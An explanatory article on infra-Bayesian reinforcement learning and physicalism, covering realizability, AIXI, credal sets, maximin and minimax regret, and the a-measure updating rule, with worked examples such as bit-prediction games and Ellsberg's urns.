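# Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning and infra-Bayesian physicalism

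## The assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot fully describe the world they act in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020 as part of AI safety research. In ordinary Bayesian theory, an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses, each a single probability distribution, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions (a credal set), and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the theory to agents that are themselves physical objects and must work out which computations the universe runs, including their own. Both frameworks are motivated by the fact that the strongest guarantees of Bayesian learning hold only if one of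 the agent's hypotheses is exactly true.

### Learning in an unknown environment

The complaint arises in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts and observes what happens. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the vocabulary with a bird in front of three levers, which release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a destiny is a complete sequence, up to the time horizon. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, and so the agent's expected reward. Regret is the difference between the expected reward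 of the best policy for the environment and that of the agent's policy. A bird that always chooses the second lever has a regret of 0.4 seeds per step.

The bird does not know the probabilities. A Bayesian agent in this position starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that observation under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior.

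AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an extreme case of this recipe. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below ("lower semicomputable" environments). Its prior is based on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. If coin flips determine the bits of a program for a universal computer, a given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. AIXI then follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Nobody can run it, because the prior is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a would-be gold standard for general intelligence, and in that role it shows what Bayesian reasoning can achieve without limits on computation.

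### What the assumption secures

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If there are countably many hypotheses, this means the agent assigns the true environment a prior probability above zero. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth".

The consistency theorem in Sterkenburg (2026), *Solomonoff Induction*, depends on the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. It concerns an agent that only predicts a sequence, by combining hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, … into a single forecast ξ(x) = Σ wᵢμᵢ(x). If one of the μᵢ generates the data, then with probability 1 the forecasts of the mixture converge to the true probabilities.

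The second result needs no assumption about the world at all. Since wᵢμᵢ(x) is one term of the sum, ξ(x) is at least as large as wᵢμᵢ(x), and taking logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ.

The left side is the agent's total logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens. So on every possible sequence, the agent's loss exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most the constant −log wᵢ. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024 can outperform the mixture by at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence.

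Bayesian prediction therefore keeps some guarantee when realizability fails. But the bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, so it guarantees little if they are all poor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, lists other possible failures: the agent's probabilities can oscillate forever, its confidence can fail to match its success rate, and its estimates of averages or of hidden causes can be arbitrarily bad.

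The bound also applies only to predictions, not to actions. A predictor sees the same next bit whatever it forecast, so it can score every hypothesis on that bit, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. According to *Embedded Agency*, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. Even under that assumption, the results are limited. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that AIXI comes to learn the true value of the policy it follows, but this doesn't guarantee that it learns the value of policies it never tries. With a sufficiently "dogmatic" prior, which from the start makes disaster seem nearly certain after any deviation, AIXI can follow a bad policy indefinitely.

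### A game the Bayesian cannot win

A small game makes the cost of a missing hypothesis concrete. In each round the agent predicts the next bit, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or abstains for 0. Its hypotheses are independent tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and its prior over the bias is uniform. Under these assumptions Bayesian updating reduces to Laplace's rule of succession: after *n* bits, *z* of them 0, the probability that the next bit is 0 equals (z + 1)/(n + 2). The actual sequence is 0101…

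| Round | Bits seen | Probability of 0 | Agent's choice | Actual bit | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | indifferent | 0 | +1, 0 or −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | predicts 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | indifferent | 0 | +1, 0 or −1 |
| 4 | 010 | 3/5 | predicts 0 | 1 | −1 |

Before every even-numbered round, the agent has seen one more 0 than 1. It gives 0 a probability above one half (2/3, then 3/5, 4/7 and so on), so it predicts 0 and loses a point. The probability keeps falling but never reaches one half, so the agent loses on every even round. Before every odd-numbered round the counts are level, and all three choices have an expected payoff of zero. If the agent breaks ties in favour of 0, it gains a point on every odd round and averages 0. If it abstains on ties it averages −1/2, and if it guesses 1 it averages −1.

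Yet the odd-numbered bits are perfectly predictable. A player who noticed only this pattern and abstained on even rounds would average +1/2 per round. The logarithmic bound holds throughout, but it does not help because no coin predicts this sequence better than a fair one.

The agent's hypotheses were poorly chosen. If we add "the bits alternate" with a prior probability of one in a million, it becomes more probable than all the coin hypotheses combined after nineteen bits. The game by itself is therefore no argument against Bayes' rule. The remaining question is whether an agent could ever have a list of hypotheses that needs no such additions.

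### Why the agent cannot contain its world

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, by a 1963 argument of Hilary Putnam's that Sterkenburg reconstructs. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considered less likely, or either bit if it rated them equally likely. This sequence is computable, and the predictor never learns it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that the program for such a sequence need be longer than the predictor by only a fixed amount. The same holds if one counts running time, since inverting a bit takes almost no time. A world can therefore defeat the agent without being much more complicated than the agent, because it needs only a copy of the agent and a way to invert its predictions.

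An agent that is part of its world faces this difficulty from the start. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which *Embedded Agency* points out would need to be as big as the agent itself. Kosoy made the point in terms of computation in a 2021 interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent does, which rules out any hypothesis that fully describes the agent or a world containing it.

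Making the agent more powerful does not remove the mismatch. AIXI is not lower semicomputable, although all its hypotheses are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment lies outside the first one's hypothesis class, and no analysis that assumes realizability applies. Replacing AIXI with a computable approximation does not solve the problem either, because, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues, no computable approximation behaves like the Solomonoff prior in the long run.

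This impossibility has limits. Wyeth and Hutter discuss "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that can answer questions about machines with access to the same device. An AIXI whose hypotheses include such machines is at the same level of computability as its environments, which restores realizability. But this requires unlimited computation, so it doesn't help an agent with a finite computing budget. Legg notes that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences vastly more complex than itself, such as a long random string followed by zeros forever. A small agent can therefore do well in some worlds more complex than itself, but it cannot have a guarantee that covers every world as complex as itself.

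Kosoy and Appel propose that an agent should be able to learn part of the truth about its world without having a hypothesis that captures all of it. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), signed Diffractor and Vanessa, they want an agent to learn and exploit the property "every other bit is a 0" even if no hypothesis could capture a pattern in the remaining bits. On AXRP, Kosoy argued that Bayesians cannot do this properly because they hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

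That claim is somewhat too strong for prediction alone. Wyeth and Hutter apply a theorem about Solomonoff's mixture, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. If a computable rule determines the bits at recognisable positions, the rescaled mixture eventually predicts those bits, even when an adversary chooses all the others. Without the rescaling, the mixture can fail on a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before. So an idealised predictor closely related to the Bayesian one does learn Kosoy and Appel's pattern. But this predictor is incomputable, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to patterns with an element of chance, and the result provides no method for choosing actions.

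### Betting against a predictor

Acting is even harder when something in the world predicts the agent. In the thought experiment from Gelb's "Dutch-booking Bayesians" (2025), a predictor called Omega offers a player bets on two yes–no questions, A and B. Omega can foresee both the answers and the player's bets. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2. Omega chooses one question to ask, and the player may bet yes, bet no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

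Bob, a Bayesian, has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet doesn't affect the truth. He calculates that each bet is worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = 5 cents, so he bets. If the two answers are independent, his intended bets are both right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks him a question he will get wrong. His actual expectation is ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Her worst-case expectation is also −47.5 cents if she bets yes on both, but 0 if she refuses, so she refuses.

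The arithmetic is right, but the example shows less than the name "Dutch book" suggests. Strictly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and it counts against the bettor because the bookmaker needs no knowledge that the bettor lacks. Bob loses only in expectation, and Omega knows the answers. Anyone who bets on coin tosses against a clairvoyant will lose, but this hardly shows that one half was the wrong probability for heads.

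Bob's trouble also comes less from using probabilities than from his certainty that the choice of question carries no information about whether he is right. As Gelb puts it, Bob must either lose or accept an odd causal picture of the world. But a Bayesian could give some weight to the crude hypothesis "whatever I bet, I win a quarter of the time". This hypothesis is odd, since yes and no cannot both be wrong, but it is still an ordinary environment. Over repeated rounds it would gain weight until the Bayesian stopped betting.

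Ingrid's refusal to bet has weaknesses too. If she tosses a coin that Omega cannot predict, and bets yes on heads and no on tails, she is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and gains 5 cents a round on average. Refusing is her best policy only if Omega can predict the coin as well. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, partly because they think an agent should not assume it has a source of randomness that the rest of the world can never read. Refusing also means that if Omega in fact picks its questions at random, Ingrid misses out on the 5 cents a round that Bob collects.

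The thought experiment does illustrate the problem of the missing hypothesis. As Kosoy argued on AXRP, an agent cannot in general predict the things that predict it, so its exact hypotheses leave out worlds that contain an Omega. Bob could guess a rule for Omega's behaviour, and might guess well, but he cannot leave the rule unspecified.

### Knightian uncertainty and the origin of the two frameworks

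Leaving it open means treating it as Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, to which the agent assigns no probabilities. This differs from spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, because the average of several distributions is itself a single distribution, which assigns a definite probability to every event. The idea is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, trace it to Isaac Levi, who in 1980 represented states of belief by sets of probability functions, and to Peter Walley, whose 1991 theory of "lower previsions" uses the lowest expectation that such a set allows. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 under which a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors.

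Kosoy told AXRP that she had probably only heard of imprecise probability in vague terms when the idea came to her, and she sees the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty of her work with Appel. She was motivated by AI alignment, where proving that a system will behave well requires a theory that still holds when the world is more complicated than the system's models. Appel set out to condense her scattered posts on "incomplete models" into one short post, but the mathematics did not work. Kosoy then found a more general structure, and five months of joint work led to the sequence of August 2020. By their own account, Kosoy contributed almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and filled in the proofs. They published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021 (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). Most work on infra-Bayesianism has stayed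 theoretical, and Aryal and colleagues present their 2026 agent as the first proof-of-concept implementation for reinforcement learning.

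## Hypotheses that describe the world only in part

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave Omega's rule unspecified because each of its hypotheses can be a credal set (a set of probability distributions), with Knightian uncertainty about which distribution is true.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes. With two outcomes, a single number fixes a distribution, so a credal set is an interval. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, as in a case Daniel Ellsberg discussed in 1961. Someone who knows nothing about the proportions has the credal set 0 ≤ P(red) ≤ 1. If she learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to 0 ≤ P(red) ≤ 1/4.

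"Convex" means any weighted average of two members is also a member. If she thinks two compositions of the urn are possible, she has no reason to rule out that a coin toss chose between them. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so there is always a worst member.

The lower expectation of a payoff *f* is its expected value under that worst member:

E_C[f] = min { E_P[f] : P ∈ C }.

If at most 25 of the balls are red, a ticket that pays $1 on black has a lower expectation of 75 cents, and one that pays $1 on red has a lower expectation of 0. Requiring convexity does not change these values, because the expected payoff under an average of several distributions can't be less than the smallest expected payoff under those distributions.

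The lower expectation of a sum can exceed the sum of the lower expectations, whereas ordinary expectations always add up. If the composition of the urn is completely unknown, a ticket on red and a ticket on black are each worth $0, but the two together are worth exactly $1 because one of them must win. A person who gave each colour a probability of one half would value each ticket at 50 cents. In general, E_C[f + g] ≥ E_C[f] + E_C[g], so the rule favours hedging. On AXRP, Kosoy described this property (concavity) as a way of making risk-averse decisions.

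A set can also describe data that no single probability fits. Gelb's article *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the estimate from Laplace's rule never converges. The interval from 1/3 to 2/3 does describe the range of these swings.

When the agent acts, the probabilities also depend on its policy. Write V(μ, π) for the expected reward of policy π in environment μ. If the hypothesis is a set B of environments, the maximin rule chooses the policy π that maximises

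min { V(μ, π) : μ ∈ B }.

Diffractor and Vanessa use the name "Murphy" for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst environment. Murphy chooses among environments, not among outcomes, so if every environment in the set gives an accident a probability of at most one in a million, Murphy can't make the accident any more likely than that.

### Half a point per round

The Bayesian in the bit-prediction game (+1 for a right prediction, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining) averaged 0 at best on the sequence 0101… The agent could instead have the hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0". Its credal set contains every distribution over infinite bit sequences that gives this property probability 1. The even-numbered bits can be anything, including fair coin tosses or the answers to a problem that no computer can solve.

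If the agent predicts 0 on every odd round and abstains on every even one, it earns *n* points in 2*n* rounds whatever the even bits are, an average of 1/2 per round. No policy can guarantee more, because in one member of the set the even bits are fair coin tosses, and no prediction of them has a positive expected payoff. A deterministic policy that predicts even bits guarantees less, because the set also contains a sequence on which all those predictions are wrong.

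A Bayesian could do equally well here with a single distribution: 0 on odd rounds, a fair coin on even rounds, and abstention whenever the expected payoff is zero. The two agents come apart when the stakes change. Suppose a right prediction on an even round pays 2 instead of 1. The Bayesian values each such bet at ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ and always accepts. If the environment inverts her predictions, she loses a point on every even round, which cancels everything she earns on the odd ones. The agent with the credal set still abstains and keeps its average of 1/2. If the even bits really are fair tosses, however, the Bayesian averages 3/4 and the cautious agent has given up a quarter of a point per round. (As in Omega's game, this assumes that neither player has a coin the environment cannot read.)

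### What takes the place of realizability

The guarantee follows directly from the definition of a minimum. If the true environment μ* belongs to B, then for every policy π

V(μ*, π) ≥ min { V(μ, π) : μ ∈ B }.

The agent doesn't need to know which member of B is the true one. Realizability required the true environment to *be* one of the hypotheses. The new requirement is that it lie *inside* one of them. A hypothesis can therefore be true without being complete, and several can be true at once: "every odd bit is 0", "every even bit is 1" and "each bit differs from the last" all hold for 0101…

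adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, finds the same move in Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting. Its guarantees apply if the truth lies in a convex set that the forecaster can compute efficiently, even if the truth itself is not efficiently computable.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that infra-Bayesianism only moves the assumption that the truth lies within what the agent considers possible. He argued that the agent does well if the truth is inside its set and badly if it is outside, and that a Bayesian could say the same after spreading a prior over the set.

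Kosoy replied that the agent can only use such a prior if it can compute the prior's predictions about the even bits. The set takes one line to describe, although it includes sequences that no computer can produce. In one possible world, the odd bits are 0 and each even bit is the opposite of what the agent predicts. By Putnam's argument, the agent can't learn to predict that sequence. Yet the sequence belongs to the set, and the agent earns its half point per round by not trying to predict the even bits.

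The reply shows that the new assumption is weaker, but it is still an assumption. The set of all environments certainly contains the true one, but it guarantees nothing useful. Narrowing the set improves the guarantee but adds a way for the hypothesis to be false. For example, a single 1 among the odd bits falsifies "every odd bit is 0", and the inequality no longer applies. A looser hypothesis that allows one 1, at an unknown place, in each block of 100 odd bits still holds with such exceptions and guarantees 98 points in 200 rounds, or 0.49 per round.

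Diffractor and Vanessa hope that the real environment has some easily computed properties that an agent can exploit. This is plausible, but the mathematics cannot prove it. In a complicated world, any property strong enough to guide action might be too detailed for the agent to compute.

Sets are also not the only way to learn about something too complex to calculate. A reader of Gelb's article imagined a learner that knows an unknown function gives either the size of a network's largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell which one the function gives by asking about a network in which all *n* points are connected to each other. The answer is *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply in the comments accepted the example but called such cases contrived. A learner that knows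 little must start from a very broad class of hypotheses, and it is hard to see how such a class could be feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe.

### Weighted mixtures and Knightian unions

An agent with several incomplete hypotheses can combine them in two ways. In a weighted mixture, it gives each hypothesis Bᵢ a prior probability wᵢ, finds the worst case within each, and averages the results:

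V_mix(π) = Σ wᵢ min { V(μ, π) : μ ∈ Bᵢ }.

In a Knightian union, it assigns no weights and takes the worst case over all the hypotheses together. (Strictly, the combined credal set is the smallest closed convex set that contains them all, but this doesn't change the worst case.)

Suppose hypothesis A puts the probability that the next bit is 1 between 0.6 and 0.8, and hypothesis B puts it between 0.1 and 0.3. The mixture gives A weight 0.9 and B weight 0.1. The payoffs are +1, −1 and 0 as before.

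| Belief | Probability of 1 | Worst case if it predicts 1 | Worst case if it predicts 0 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | predicts 1 |
| B alone | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.8 | +0.4 | predicts 0 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.55 to 0.75 | +0.1 | −0.5 | predicts 1 |
| Knightian union | 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 | abstains |

The mixture is itself a credal set. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, it consists of every distribution that can be made by picking a point from each set and averaging the points using the prior. For example, the lowest probability that the mixture gives to the outcome 1 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. In an intermediate case, the agent knows only that A's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.9. It then also assumes the worst weight in that range, and in this example it abstains.

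The weights matter most when one hypothesis is a more detailed version of another. Every distribution that satisfies "the bits alternate, starting with 0" also satisfies "every odd bit is 0". The union of the two is therefore the broader hypothesis, and an agent that uses it abstains on even rounds however long the bits keep alternating.

Suppose the alternating hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 and the broader one 0.99. One policy is to predict 1 on even rounds until the first mistake and abstain on them afterwards. Compared with never predicting even bits, this gains *m* points over *m* even rounds if the bits alternate, and loses at most one point under the broader hypothesis. The net value is 0.01*m* − 0.99, which is positive if the game has at least 100 even rounds. The agent then prefers to test the pattern, and on the actual sequence it earns a full point per round instead of half a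 point. In the comments on the introductory post, Appel predicted much the same behaviour, with the agent making occasional bets on bits it might be able to predict and stopping if it kept losing.

An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a prior over hypotheses, each of which is now a set of environments. The prior's weights determine how much the agent will risk under one hypothesis to gain under another, and they need not mean that nature drew a hypothesis at random. They can favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI's prior does.

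### The objection that maximin is too pessimistic

Another commenter on the introductory post asked why an agent should choose its policy by the worst case when the worst case can be so far from the average. People don't, for example, plan their day around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answered that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. One hypothesis can put an upper bound on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what is, in her words, "not only unknown but unknowable".

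A third commenter imagined an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor could come through the ceiling at any time, and thought the agent should ignore the meteor and play. Appel replied that it would. Suppose the agent gives 95% to the hypothesis that the machines work as normal and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does. The value of a policy is then 0.95 times its value at the machines, plus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The same would be true of a meteor that brought everyone eternal bliss.

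But the commenters noticed that some actions keep some value even if a meteor is coming, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Suppose playing is worth 10 without a meteor and 0 with one, while goodbyes are worth 2 without a meteor and 1 with one. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor compares the worst cases, 0 and 1, and spends its time on goodbyes. An agent that gives 95% weight to no meteor and 5% to a meteor values playing at 9.5 and goodbyes at 1.95, so it plays. Appel accepted the result for Knightian uncertainty and relied on the one for weighted hypotheses. A weighted meteor hypothesis changes behaviour only where the precaution takes little away from ordinary life, like a call to one's parents.

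A commenter raised a harder case, worrying that the agent would destroy useful resources to keep them from a hypothetical enemy. Here the worst case depends on the agent's actions, so the hypothesis still affects its choice. In Appel's calculation, the agent acts normally if *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *p* is the probability that the world is normal, *L* is what the agent would lose by burning its energy supplies in a normal world, and *G* is what it would gain by burning them in the hostile one. With *p* = 0.95, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the loss for the agent to burn them. The commenter came to suspect that this was just Pascal's mugging, the puzzle of how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, which is also a problem for Bayesians.

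These replies answer the charge that a maximin agent must be paralysed, but they rely mostly on the prior, and an agent with too few hypotheses can still be needlessly timid. In Gelb's sequence of ever longer runs, for example, an agent that knew only that the chance of heads was between 1/3 and 2/3 on each toss would abstain forever and earn nothing. The Bayesian with Laplace's rule is wrong for about the first third of each run, until the counts of heads and tails even out, and right for the rest. By the end of each run it has averaged about +1/3 per toss, even though its probabilities never converge.

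Kosoy argues for using the worst case, rather than the best case or something in between, because only the worst case gives a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis that the agent can learn, the agent eventually gets at least the reward that the hypothesis guarantees. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes guarantees of this kind, for general environments, as the main motivation for developing the theory. These guarantees are lower bounds, and Diffractor and Kosoy point out that an agent without a real adversary will do better than its worst case. How much better depends on the environment, and the maximin rule does not count this extra reward.

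### Minimax regret

A less gloomy rule also does without probabilities. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. If V*(μ) is the highest expected reward available in μ, the rule minimises

max { V*(μ) − V(μ, π) : μ ∈ B }.

In the meteor example, an agent that plays the machines has a regret of at most 1 point, which occurs if the meteor comes. An agent that says goodbye has a regret of 8 points if the meteor doesn't come. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret therefore plays the machines, whereas one that uses unweighted maximin says goodbye.

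The rule is less helpful when part of the world is unpredictable in principle. In the bit game, V*(μ) is the score of a player who knows every even bit in advance. On each even round, abstaining scores one point less than that player, and a wrong prediction scores two points less. No policy can make the average shortfall shrink to zero over the whole set, so we can't use this regret to distinguish an agent that has learned all it can from one that has learned nothing. Infra-Bayesian regret bounds instead use a benchmark the agent can reach, the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis, which here is half a point per round.

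Kosoy noted that maximin can reproduce minimax regret if the hypotheses may depend on the reward function. One subtracts V*(μ) from the agent's reward in each environment μ and then maximises the worst case. Each environment then has a constant as well as its probabilities, like the a-measures that infra-Bayesian updating requires.

### Robust decision processes and imprecise probability

Planning for the worst member of a set is also familiar from engineering. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with a list of states, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a basic robust MDP, the designer supplies a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent plans for the worst of them. Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a similar process, the "crisp supra-MDP", in which credal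 sets specify the transitions. The sequence also connects these processes with stochastic games, where an opponent helps determine the next state.

A single supra-MDP is therefore much like a robust planning problem, but an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many such hypotheses and must learn which it can rely on. The agent can also use a credal set to simplify a world whose probabilities are definite. Suppose a machine has a thousand internal configurations, and pressing its button works with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the configuration. The agent can merge the configurations into one state with the interval [0.7, 0.9]. It can no longer exploit the details, but any guarantee it derives from the simplified model still holds for the full one.

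Classical imprecise probability also uses credal sets, but it does not always determine a choice. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the bit is 1, and the probability of a 1 is between 0.55 and 0.75, as in the mixture above. In Walley's theory, a person with these beliefs would buy the ticket below 55 cents and sell it above 75. At 60 cents, she may regard buying and not buying as incomparable. Under maximin, she would not buy at 60 cents, because her worst-case expectation would be a loss of 5 cents.

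adamShimi separates the older work from infra-Bayesianism by its purpose: it gave guarantees about predictions, whereas reinforcement learning needs guarantees about expected reward. That is too sharp a line, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule was already about expected utility. The clearer difference is that an infra-Bayesian agent learns from the consequences of its own actions over a long series of choices.

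Recent work applies credal sets to supervised learning, where a system learns to predict outputs from example inputs and has no policy that could affect the data. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, assumes that the training and test data come from distributions in the same credal set. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring such a set from several training sets, and derives error bounds both with and without realizability. In both papers, the credal set describes how the data may vary.

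An agent that acts repeatedly must also revise its beliefs between actions. Credal sets alone are not enough, because updating each distribution in the set separately can lead the agent to abandon a plan that was optimal when chosen. Kosoy and Appel generalised credal sets to infradistributions to solve this problem.

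## Updating on evidence without abandoning earlier plans

Ellsberg's best-known urn shows how separate updating goes wrong. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black for a prize of 1. If it is, the agent receives 1 without betting.

Let *p* be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − *p*. Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans:

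- Betting on red pays off if the ball is red or yellow, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*) = 1 − *p*. In the worst case this is 1/3.
- Betting on black pays off if the ball is black or yellow, with probability *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3, whatever the urn contains.

The maximin rule therefore chooses black. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in its credal set. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *p*), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case probability is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red.

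The agent drops its plan as soon as the announcement comes, even though it made the plan for exactly this announcement. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its remaining options after any observation as it would have ranked them in advance. An agent that foresees its own switch to red can count on only 1/3 instead of 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to place its bet before the announcement, and so to avoid free information.

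### What separate conditioning throws away

adamShimi traces the trouble to two losses. One is the relative likelihood of the evidence. "Not yellow" is certain if the urn has 60 black balls, but has a probability of only 1/3 if it has none. After separate conditioning, both urns are in the set on an equal footing, with no trace of this difference.

This loss can reverse a plan by itself. Suppose that yellow pays nothing, and that the agent has a third option, a fixed payment of 1/2 if the ball is not yellow. In advance, the bet on red is worth exactly 1/3. The fixed payment is worth ½ × (1/3 + *p*), which could be as little as 1/6, because without black balls the agent would collect it only a third of the time. So the agent plans to bet on red. After the announcement, if the agent conditions each distribution separately, the fixed payment is worth 1/2 and the bet on red is worth 1/3 in the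 worst case, so the agent takes the payment. If each distribution instead keeps the factor 1/3 + *p*, which is the probability it gave to the evidence, the worst-case values remain 1/6 for the payment and 1/3 for red, and the agent still bets on red.

In the original game, where yellow pays 1, that factor is not enough. With it, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth *p*, whose worst case is still 0. Black was the better plan because black and yellow balls always total 60, so an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones, which also pay 1. After the evidence excludes yellow, the agent no longer counts the yellow payoff that would offset a shortage of black balls.

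### A-measures and infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution. An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and *b* ≥ 0 is a constant. It gives a reward function *f* the value

λE_μ[*f*] + *b*.

The scale factor λ records how probable the evidence so far was under μ, and the constant *b* records the expected reward from histories that the evidence has ruled out. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and *b* = 0. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and any bounded reward function can be rescaled to fit this range.

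A set H of a-measures gives *f* its lowest value within the set:

E_H[*f*] = min { λE_μ[*f*] + *b* : (λμ, *b*) ∈ H }.

An infradistribution is a set of this kind that is non-empty, closed and convex and that meets a continuity condition. It also satisfies E_H[0] = 0 and E_H[1] = 1, so a reward of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1. Finally, it includes every element that one could add without changing the value of any reward function.

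This last condition meets the requirement in Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction that two hypotheses should count as different only if they differ in some way that matters. Two sets that give every reward function the same value become the same infradistribution once all the harmless elements have been added. Some of these elements, called "sa-measures", have negative "probabilities" in places and a constant large enough to compensate. They simplify the mathematics, and one can ignore them when calculating values.

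Kosoy and Appel also proved that the values determine the set. Any rule that assigns values to reward functions comes from exactly one infradistribution if it is concave, suitably continuous and normalised as above, and never gives a lower value to a higher reward. If the rule is also linear, the infradistribution is an ordinary probability distribution. At this level, the two theories differ only in that infra-Bayesianism requires the rule to be concave rather than linear, which is why so many notions from probability theory, such as products and mixtures, have infra-Bayesian versions.

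### The update, step by step

Let *L* be the observed event, and let *g* be the reward the agent would have received in the histories outside *L*. The update has three steps.

1. Restrict each measure λμ to *L* by deleting the part outside it, without rescaling the rest.
2. Add the expected reward of the deleted part to the constant. If *L* also stands for the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, the new constant is *b* + λE_μ[(1 − *L*)*g*].
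3. Renormalise the whole set. Subtract the lowest constant in the set from every constant, then divide every measure and constant by the same number, chosen so that a reward of 1 has value 1.

The third step changes all a-measures in the same way, so it cannot change which action is best. The function *L* can also take values between 0 and 1, for evidence that makes some outcomes less likely without ruling them out, such as a report from a witness who sometimes confuses colours.

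In the urn, the restricted measure gives 1/3 to red and *p* to black. If yellow pays *y*, the constant is *y*(2/3 − *p*). Both the measure and the constant change linearly with *p*, so the worst case always occurs at one of the two extreme compositions. (For the same reason, Aryal and colleagues' implementation needs to store only the corner points of an infradistribution.) The values after the first two steps are as follows.

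| Yellow pays | Black balls in urn | Measure on red | Measure on black | Constant | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
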